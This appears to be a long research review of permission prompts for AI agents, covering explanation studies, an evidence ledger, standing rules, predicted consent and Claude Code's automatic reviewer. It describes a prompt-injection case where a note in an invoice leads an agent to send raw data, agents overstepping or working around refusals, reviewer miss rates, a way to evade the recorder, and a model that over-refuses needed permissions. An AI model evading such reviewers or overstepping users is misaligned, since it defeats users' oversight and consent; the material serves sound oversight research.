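AI explanations can still be useful. Many people who now use agents don't understand a command such as "python3 setup.py", and an AI can explain it in terms that suit each reader. It can also answer questions, which a purpose string cannot do. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they wanted to question the agent about its justifications.

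Explanations have helped under some conditions. They reduced overreliance on AI when the mazes were largest, and people who saw them accepted more correct answers in both recent experiments with AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites research in which explanations improved people's decisions about what to delegate to an AI. Those explanations made it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from the person's. An agent could do something similar by stating where its action departs from the user's instruction.

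Explanations that make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers can still be worth having if the AI is usually right. In the experiment with Theta, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. If rationales had the same effects on 1,000 agent requests, 20 of them improper, people would mistakenly refuse about 108 fewer requests and mistakenly approve about one more. The benefit would outweigh the harm unless a mistaken approval does more than about 117 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

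Real users may have much less to gain from rationales. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users already approve 93% to 97% of permission prompts, so a rationale could prevent a mistaken refusal in at most 70 of every 1,000 requests. Each additional mistaken approval could still do just as much harm.

The ability to ask questions also helps only people who use it, and a satisfying explanation may discourage them from doing so. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, only 28% did.

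Asking more questions may not be enough either. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to find out which one was deceiving them. They succeeded in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average, at 56.4%, although they may have asked more because they were less sure. Questions work best when the answers lead to something the user can check, such as a line in the file.

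A system other than the one making the request could also write the explanation. *SCOPE* (2026) describes software that uses several AI agents to extract an app's permission explanation from a screenshot, infer what the app actually uses the permission for, and suggest better wording. A similar tool could explain a command that an AI agent asks to run to someone who can't read it.

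## Requests that show effects a person can check

A permission request doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its own action. Other software can record what the agent has done and state what the next step would do. In the invoice case, a request built this way might have three parts (the last two texts are invented):

| Part | Who supplies it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The user, quoted word for word | "summary totals only" |
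| The effect | Software that the agent can't alter | "Sends report.csv to the auditor. The file contains 340 raw invoice rows." |
| The reason | The agent, under a label that marks it as unchecked | "Sends the reconciled report to the auditor, as you asked." |

The file plainly conflicts with the instruction, so the user can refuse without relying on the agent's reason.

A label showing who wrote each explanation matters because many people don't know. Shen and colleagues suggest that iOS add one to its permission dialogs, but they did not test whether it would make people more sceptical.

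### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

For cases like the invoice example, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Behind the screen, a recorder logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's description of them. It also tracks what each file was made from. If the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the recorder applies this rule:

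L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L is the set of sources behind a file. Under the rule, a new file inherits at least all the sources of its inputs, so copying the invoice rows into report.csv can't hide where they came from.

Hossain and colleagues followed four principles: restate the user's intent, tie the approval to the exact action, combine the action with its history, and let the user check every claim. The screen opens with the user's restriction, so the user doesn't have to remember it. Below that, it lists the tool, file and recipient from the recorder's data. If any of these change after the user reviews them, the software checks again.

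A short statement just above the decision buttons connects the earlier steps to the pending one. The user reads there that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the action would send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the two logged events that support the statement, and the user can open them. It also shows where any evidence is missing.

The statement doesn't call the action a violation, so the user still has to draw that conclusion. It could also be clearer, because summary totals are built from raw invoice rows too, and the same sentence could describe a proper report. One of the highlighted events shows that the agent selected the raw rows themselves. A direct statement of what the file contains would spare the user that check.

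### What 80 reviewers approved

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other interfaces. The first, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third also included the user's instruction and a full log in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

Each of the 80 volunteers used one interface and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The table gives the pooled results from all 960 decisions, with d′ and c calculated from the approval rates. Volunteers rated their own workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

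| Interface | Unsafe requests approved (F) | Proper requests approved (H) | d′ | c | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

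People who saw more evidence were better at telling unsafe requests from proper ones (a higher d′) and less inclined to approve requests in general (a higher c). Greater caution alone would have blocked many more proper requests. If people with the conventional prompt had become strict enough to approve only 24.2% of unsafe requests, without getting better at telling the two kinds apart, they would have approved about 71% of proper requests, compared with the 85.8% that people with the ledger approved.

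Participants also understood more with the ledger, answering 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1% with the conventional prompt. This suggests that they were not just following a hint, and the ledger gave no verdict to follow.

However, only 20 people used each interface. Discrimination (d′) was 0.52 higher with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and the 95% interval would be about 0 to 1.1 even if all the decisions were independent. Each person made several decisions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The fall in unsafe approvals is much clearer than the improvement in discrimination.

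The benefit of organising the facts is even less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes no effect. People did decide about five seconds faster with the ledger. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface, perhaps because one statement can't convey a long chain.

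The ledger doubled the time per decision and raised the workload by more than half compared with the conventional prompt. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would prevent about six unsafe approvals, cause about 57 more mistaken refusals and add nearly five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments and outgoing files, but hardly for every edit to a draft.

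These volunteers also knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month may stop reading the ledger, as people do with other prompts.

### Explanations written by the phone's system

Phone systems could also supply facts that developers leave out. Shen and colleagues tested this with 1,200 smartphone users, who imagined a restaurant app requesting their contacts, a ride-sharing app requesting their calendar and a utility company's app requesting their location. Participants answered each request twice, first with the ordinary dialog and then with an added message on one of six topics. Some saw an encouraging message, such as that the app would not access their contacts when they weren't using it, and others saw a discouraging one, such as that it would.

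These are the results for Android users and the restaurant app:

| Topic of the message | Switched from allow to deny after a discouraging message | Switched from deny to allow after an encouraging message |
|---|---|---|
| Access in the background | 46.4% | 7.7% |
| Sending or storing data | 24.0% | 21.4% |
| App's rating | 61.5% | 3.1% |
| Reviews about the permission | 48.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of users who allowed it | 37.0% | 0.0% |
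| Privacy and security certificates | 52.0% | 17.9% |

Discouraging messages also usually changed more minds for the other apps and among iPhone owners. Each percentage comes from only about 25 people, so the differences between topics are unreliable. Nobody answered twice without a new message, so some people may have switched only because the researchers asked again.

The experiment can't measure discrimination directly, since the researchers assigned the messages without deciding which requests were improper. But it suggests how much truthful messages could help. About 47% of Android users initially allowed the restaurant app's request. Suppose two versions of the app look identical, but only one reads contacts in the background, which the user objects to. With no message, users couldn't tell the versions apart, so d′ would be zero. If truthful messages changed minds at the rates in the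 table, about 51% of people would allow the harmless version and 25% the other, giving a d′ of about 0.7.

These sentences would be useless if developers could choose the encouraging one. Shen and colleagues point out that an operating system can log background access itself, and that software analysis can detect some data transfers. Ratings and reviews are easier to manipulate.

Participants rated the share of other users who had allowed the request as the least helpful topic for a message, yet discouraging messages about it changed between 29% and 58% of the decisions to allow. Many people apparently followed other users' choices without finding that information very helpful. The study doesn't report how much time the messages took or whether people found them annoying.

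### Making people look

Better facts help only if people read them. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to draw attention to the most important line in a dialog. They asked people to evaluate online games, then showed them what looked like a genuine Windows dialog on a game's website. In one experiment, the dialog asked them to install software from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". In the other, a game requested access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer.

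Some dialogs highlighted the important line and disabled the approval button for five or ten seconds. Others made people retype the line. The table shows the share of people who approved each request and the d′ calculated from those shares.

| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" | d′ | Allowed access to all files | Allowed a cookie | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
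| Plain | 61% | 63% | 0.06 | 51% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Highlight, 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 0.73 | 27% | 36% | 0.26 |
| Highlight, 10-second delay | not tested | not tested | – | 19% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Retyping | 32% | 60% | 0.70 | 7% | 23% | 0.74 |

With the plain dialog, people could hardly tell the fake publisher from the real one. The five-second delay halved the number of installations from the fake publisher and barely affected the others. But for the file request, delays mostly made people refuse both versions. The ten-second delay made people more cautious but no better at telling the two versions apart, since d′ was the same as with the plain dialog.

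This may be because a misspelled company name looks wrong as soon as someone reads it, whereas "website cookie" may worry people who don't know what a cookie is. The permission experiment also had only about 30 to 40 people for each version of the special dialogs, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Reading the publisher's name did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and still installed it, 23 could identify the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling but installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A user might likewise read that report.csv contains raw rows and assume that the agent has a good reason for including them.

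Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested people who had grown used to a dialog. When its message changed, between 44% and 74% of people noticed immediately if the dialog had used a delay or required some action, compared with at most 20% if it was plain or only colourful. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), reports that two designs that forced people to interact with the text kept working however often people had seen them.

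A replication casts some doubt on that resistance. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested the design that makes people swipe the mouse across the important line. With this design, 55% of people responded correctly to the changed message after one earlier exposure, but only 37% did after 20. The plain dialog did worse at both points, falling from 28% to 15%.

The swipe also slowed people down. On the first dialog, they needed 32 seconds with it and 9 without. By the twentieth, they needed a median of 4.7 seconds with it and 2.0 without. Retyping took longer still, and Busse and colleagues note that participants in the earlier research widely found it annoying.

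A platform can also vary a warning's appearance without creating extra work for the user. Anderson and colleagues found that varied warnings held people's attention much better than fixed ones, both in brain scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that the advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment. Varied warnings also slowed the decline in refusals among the students who installed apps for three weeks, but did not stop it. However, people may find a fake dialog harder to recognise if the real one has no fixed look.

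Any of these designs could backfire if a product used it for every request. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned off approval prompts, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Someone who has to retype a file name 50 times a day has a strong reason to turn prompts off too. Products can reserve these designs for riskier actions. Wang and colleagues describe administrator settings in Cursor, a programming tool, that can allow or block an action, show a warning, or require an extra step.

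### Thinking before reading the agent's reason

Attention-drawing dialogs get people to look at a line of text, while cognitive forcing gets them to think for themselves before they accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing, in which people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the comparison designs, the advice and its explanation appeared immediately.

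The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended replacements but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. When it was wrong, people given immediate explanations followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%.

People who got no AI advice found the right ingredient in those same meals 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The reduction in overreliance was not significant on a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement. Overall performance was about the same with and without forcing. Judging from the averages, people with forcing found the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time compared with 72% without it.

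Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a 5-point scale) but not significantly more demanding. In general, people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose between permission screens by user satisfaction might therefore pick the worse one.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a milder approach in which people see only part of an explanation and have to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in experiments with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 correcting short texts.

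When an agent requests permission, the platform could show the instruction and the recorded effect first, and the agent's reason only if the user asks for it. Users who want the reason would need one extra click, while a 30-second wait per request would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 requests. These experiments tested advice about meals, paths and grammar, so the effects on permission decisions may be different.

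### What else a request could tell the user

Facts about the action don't always tell people what their choice will lead to. A request could also cover the following points, shown here with invented wording:

| Addition | In the invoice case | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user can undo it | "You can't recall this email once it is sent." | A proposal by Salerno and colleagues, not tested |
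| A narrower alternative | "Send the totals without the invoice rows." | Survey answers about location access on iPhones |
| What happens on refusal | "Nothing will be sent. The agent can still edit the report." | One practitioner's experience |
| The strongest reason to refuse | "You asked for totals only, and this file also contains invoice rows." | The discouraging messages tested by Shen and colleagues |

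Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and give stronger warnings or require an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. This is more precise than warning about every deletion, since deleting a file that has a backup may be harmless, while sending a file to the wrong person can do lasting damage.

The statement has to describe a real way to reverse the decision, because people were more willing to grant phone permissions after a reminder that they could change them later. They may never use that option. Of the 4,636 Android users whose settings Shen and colleagues collected, 61.8% (roughly 2,900) had at least one older app that received all its permissions at installation. Only one of them had withdrawn such permissions, although 80% of Android users in a separate survey knew that they could.

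Offering a narrower option gives people more choice and can make the broader request clearer. Apple added an option to iPhone location dialogs that allows access only while the app is in use. Among iPhone owners in Shen and colleagues' survey, 83% understood that "Always allow" would let an app read their location in the background. In a 2013 survey, before the option existed, only 17% knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the app on screen. The surveys differed in other ways, but the narrower option probably helped people notice what the broader one included.

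If an agent proposes an alternative, the platform would need to check it as carefully as the original request. For example, "a shorter version" of report.csv might leave out some columns but still contain the raw rows.

It is unclear what a refusal rules out. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a user denies a request. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent continued with another approach after several refusals, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit. The invoice user might refuse to let the agent email report.csv and later find the rows in a shared folder. A promise that "nothing will be sent" is therefore only as reliable as the software that enforces it. If refusal blocks just one tool call, the prompt should make that clear.

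Agents usually give only reasons to proceed, so stating the strongest reason to refuse would add balance. But the discouraging phone messages could make people refuse good requests as well as bad ones. A system required to object every time would also object to harmless requests, and users would learn to ignore its objections. An objection would be more useful if it appeared only when recorded facts conflict with the user's instruction. An experimenter could then test whether it helps users tell good requests from bad ones, which would raise d′, or merely lowers approvals.

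### When the trusted summary is wrong

Software outside the agent can also miss a file, misinterpret the user's instruction or describe an effect badly. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger's summary is "a new point of trust" and that a confident error could mislead reviewers. Their participants saw only correct statements, so the study can't show how many errors people would catch. The researchers call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

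Suppose, pessimistically, that everyone approves an unsafe request whenever the ledger describes it wrongly. The ledger would then lose its estimated advantage over the plain log if it were wrong about 11% of unsafe requests, and over the conventional prompt at about 41%. Real users would probably catch some errors, so the true thresholds should be higher. But the thresholds also depend on uncertain approval rates from 20 people per interface.

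Links to the underlying evidence are the main safeguard, but people may rarely open them, as happened with the extra explanation in Chrome's certificate warnings. A user who trusts the ledger's statement completely will miss its errors.

An error in the recorder's summary is still different from a misleading rationale, because the note planted in the vendor's invoice can influence what the agent writes but can't rewrite the recorder's log. Engineers can also test the recorder on thousands of known cases and fix the errors they find, which is much harder to do with a sentence the agent writes anew for each request. But an attacker who knows what the recorder doesn't cover could work around it, for example by having the agent move data through a program that leaves no usable record. Showing the gap would then warn the user, but they would still have to decide without the fact they need.

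## Fewer requests: rules set in advance, prediction and automatic review

The Cumulative Consent Ledger doubled the time people spent on each decision, so an agent product could use it for only a small share of requests. The rest have to be settled without the user reviewing each one. The user can write rules in advance, or software can predict the user's answer from earlier answers. A product can also ask at better moments, or have a second model review actions in the user's place. Each approach reduces the number of prompts but also changes what the user has agreed to.

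### Standing rules

Users who set rules in advance can decide what to allow without a half-finished task waiting on their answer. Ting Yan tested whether such rules protect people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a 2026 experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

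One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model let eight necessary actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining participants set rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

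| | Approve each action | Automatic review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they did not reliably save time in such a short session. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review did, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

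Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

This explains why the rules helped so little, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. Some of the gap in approval rates arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But even counting every overreach action, including those the rules blocked, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Yan recruited some of the group with rules later, but the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among the participants assigned at random. People may have felt that their rules had already protected them,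 but the experiment did not test this.

The result for the group with automatic review is also discouraging. Seven of its ten prompts were about overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who approved everything. Yet this group did not refuse more, as it should have if removing harmless prompts made people more careful with the rest. However, the study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to develop the fatigue that fewer prompts would relieve.

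Some of the approvals may have been meaningful consent. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but a person who knowingly accepts a useful extra has authorised it. Other approvals are harder to defend as consent. In 56 cases, a rule-writer received a prompt about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

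Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because the categories were broad. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride the user had requested. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. In the invoice case, though, a rule allowing email to the auditor would have let the raw rows through. To stop them, a rule would have to refer to the file's contents, and the software would have to recognise those contents.

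Even simple categories of action are hard to recognize reliably. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's description and decides whether it spends, sends, deletes and so on. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Someone who writes "never delete anything" is therefore relying on the classifier to recognize which tools delete things.

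Programmers seem to have the opposite problem and commit too readily. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow Python or a similar interpreter, which can run any code. A user may write "allow Python" with the project's own test scripts in mind. On O'Neill's account, the user has then consented only to running those scripts, although the software will allow far more.

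### Predicting the answer

If people won't commit to rules, software could try to infer what they would have chosen. Researchers first explored this on phones, where a person's first answer to an app's request usually still applies when the app makes the same request in different circumstances. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, proposed a classifier for Android that would learn from a person's past decisions and behaviour, answer most requests itself, and ask the person only when its prediction was uncertain.

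Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, applied the idea to agents. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. A language model then predicted each person's new answers from their earlier answers, facts about them such as their age group, and high-confidence predictions from a second system, which looked for people with similar histories.

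The combined system predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly, while a program that always granted permission would have been right 69% of the time. With no history for a person, the system's accuracy was 66.9%. This rose to 77.7% when it had the person's answers to one to four earlier scenarios. With full history, the system granted 85.2% of the requests that people wanted to grant and 15.2% of those they wanted to refuse, a d′ of about 2.1.

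The test also left out the cases people were least sure about. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave to fewer than half of the requests for necessary data. Like the people in Yan's experiment, participants usually preferred to keep the decision open.

A system can leave uncertain cases to the user. When one system answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. At those rates, out of 1,000 requests it would settle 259, get about 15 wrong, and pass 741 back to the user. It predicted every answer about hobbies correctly, but only 59% of answers about payment details. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusals, which are usually safer than wrongly granting permission.

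A more basic objection is that past approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy without protecting anyone. More data would only make the program better at imitating careless approvals.

Wu and colleagues' participants were probably more alert than most users, since the researchers had asked them about privacy first and warned them that the assistant might collect too much. They still made mistakes that a model could learn as preferences. They shared data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a tool needed it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that the tool didn't need it. This suggests that many of them wanted to share only what was necessary but misjudged what that was.

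Developers could reduce this problem by training on better evidence, such as decisions that people took time over or later reversed. Even then, correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will accept an operation still has to ask. Users can agree to let a prediction system act on its guesses about what they would allow, but they are then consenting to the system, not to each thing it shares.

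### Asking at a better moment

Some designs leave the decision with the user but make it part of something the user is already doing. In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, in which an app displays a camera button that the operating system draws and protects. Pressing the button takes a picture and gives the app access to the camera for that purpose. The app needs neither a dialog nor a rationale, because pressing the button shows what the user wants. An agent product could do something similar by having the user pick the file that goes to the auditor. This approach would not work for steps the agent thinks of itself, because the user has no reason to press a button for them.

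Google has made some permission requests in Chrome easier to ignore. When a website wants to send notifications and Chrome predicts that the visitor will refuse, the browser can show a small icon in the address bar instead of a dialog. Visitors can click the icon if they want notifications. Ignoring it counts as refusal, which suits a request that most people don't want. An agent could request optional permissions this way, but not permissions it needs to finish a task.

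An agent could also ask users to approve a whole plan, and users reject plans far more often than single actions. A plan gives them a chance to change the goal or the method before the agent has done any work. In the invoice case, however, the agent would have written the plan before reading the vendor's note, so an honest plan would have listed sending totals to the auditor. Approving that plan would not be consent to what happened later. Something else would still have to check whether the agent followed the plan.

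Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should stop during a task and ask the user to check its progress. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. In simplified form, the expected time spent on checking and repairing those n steps is:

C + (1 − pⁿ)R

C is the time a check takes, and R is the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work after it. R grows with the number of steps since the last check, so more frequent checks take more time in total but leave less work to redo. One of the researchers' tasks had 12 image-editing steps with a 91% success rate each, so the chance of no mistake was 69% after four steps and 32% by the end. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that take the least time overall.

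Zhou and colleagues tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came in tasks where the mistake happened early, and checkpoints made tasks slightly slower when it happened late.

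These results concern efficiency rather than consent. The model assumes that the user can correct any mistake by redoing some steps, which works for a shopping cart but not for a sent email. An agent could send the raw rows between two well-timed checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions for this reason. Agents have also become more reliable since the study, and as p approaches 1 the formula gives fewer checks, however much harm a rare mistake could do.

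### How automatic review decides

Automatic review removes the user from most decisions. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, go ahead without review. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules such as "allow Python" that are broad enough to let any code run. Everything else goes to a reviewing model, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then checks anything it flagged more carefully. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed or ask the user.

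The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". It also removes tool results, where an attacker may have planted instructions. In the invoice case, the reviewer would see the words "summary totals only" and the commands that built and sent report.csv, but not the vendor's note or the agent's assurance that it was doing what the user asked.

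Anthropic does not show its automatic reviewer the agent's justifications because it decided the reviewer would judge better without them. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. But the test added both at once, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the justifications. People may also need an explanation of a command that a model can understand without one.

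The instructions to the reviewer set a strict standard for consent, under which anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix.

### How well automatic review works

Anthropic tested an early version on ordinary actions by its own employees, on real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

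| Result | Quick decision only | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real oversteps missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reconsidering made the reviewer more permissive, but also better at telling proper actions from improper ones. If the ordinary actions count as proper and the real oversteps as improper, d′, a measure of this ability, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. There were only 52 real oversteps, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

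In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

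In the later study with planted commands, the automatic reviewer caught 89% of them. The human testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so the two together would have caught just under 90%. The danger was evident from the commands themselves, and a reviewer's advantage may be smaller when the danger depends on what a particular user wants. Yan cites a separate stress test in which auto mode missed some oversteps after deliberately ambiguous instructions.

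Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would look lower even if the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic, which sells the product, carried out the analysis. The result fits the planted-command study, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

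Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only about 0.1% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models provided nearly all of the resistance. Automatic review made a larger difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%.

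After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This gives the user control when the agent seems to be in trouble, but it relies on human attention in the sessions where a careless approval could do the most damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Agents that answer requests for the user

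An agent can also receive permission requests. While it books a flight or sets an alarm, it encounters app and website dialogs written for people, and it may answer them without telling the user.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on Android tasks. Partway through each task, a dialog requested a permission the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm, or one it did not need, such as the microphone. The researchers then repeated the test with one added instruction telling the agent to consider whether the task really required the permission. The table shows how often each model granted the two kinds of request, with d′ calculated from those rates.

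| Model | Needed | Unneeded | d′ | Needed, with instruction | Unneeded, with instruction | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% | – | 94.0% | 22.7% | 2.30 |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 1.54 | 92.6% | 18.2% | 2.35 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 1.27 | 68.2% | 15.7% | 1.48 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 1.11 | 34.9% | 2.6% | 1.56 |

The instruction made all four models stricter and improved discrimination in the three for which d′ can be compared. However, GPT-5 became so strict that it refused almost two-thirds of the permissions it needed. Newer models may do better.

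The models also accepted a reason that made no sense. In one dialog, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. The models granted this request in 43 of 56 trials when the agent's task was to create a calendar event, but in only 6 of 41 when the task was to play music. The stated reason was the same both times, so the models seem to have relied on whether the app matched the task.

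Cookie notices show a similar pattern. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, ran 24,120 trials with six models on imitation websites. Agents with no privacy instructions accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials where they answered the notice. When the user's instructions said they must deny all cookies, agents still accepted them 14.4% of the time.

The overall figure averages over large differences between models and notice designs. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 1.8% of the time and the older GPT-4o-mini 46.7%. When the notice had no button for declining, agents with the instruction accepted in 46.7% of trials, although they could have stopped and told the user. Without the instruction, agents accepted 92.0% of the time with the plain design, but only 24.6% when the notice spelled out the consequences of accepting. Clear disclosure therefore seems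 to influence models' choices, at least when it concerns the effect of the choice.

Sometimes nobody decides whether to consent. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight products, four of which accepted all cookies in at least one situation. One version of Browser Use did so every time because its developers had bundled a browser extension that removes cookie notices by accepting the cookies. Google's Project Mariner asked the user how to proceed, and Perplexity's Comet blocked the notices without consenting on the user's behalf.

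A website may record an agent's click as the user's consent. But the GDPR's definition of consent requires the person to indicate a specific and informed wish, and someone who asked an agent to find cheap shoes has said nothing about tracking. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that would answer routine notices according to the user's stated preferences, pass unclear or risky ones to the user, and keep its reasoning open to review. Its clicks would then be based at least partly on what the user wants.

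### Consent to a policy or reviewer

People who rely on rules, predictions or a reviewer have given one broad consent instead of many narrow ones. Faden and Beauchamp accept that this consent can be genuine, since a patient can autonomously leave medical decisions to a doctor. But the patient must know that the doctor is deciding. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" and apparently got automatic review instead, so they had not consented to it. It is also doubtful whether people have consented when they get auto mode by default, with a notice they may not have read.

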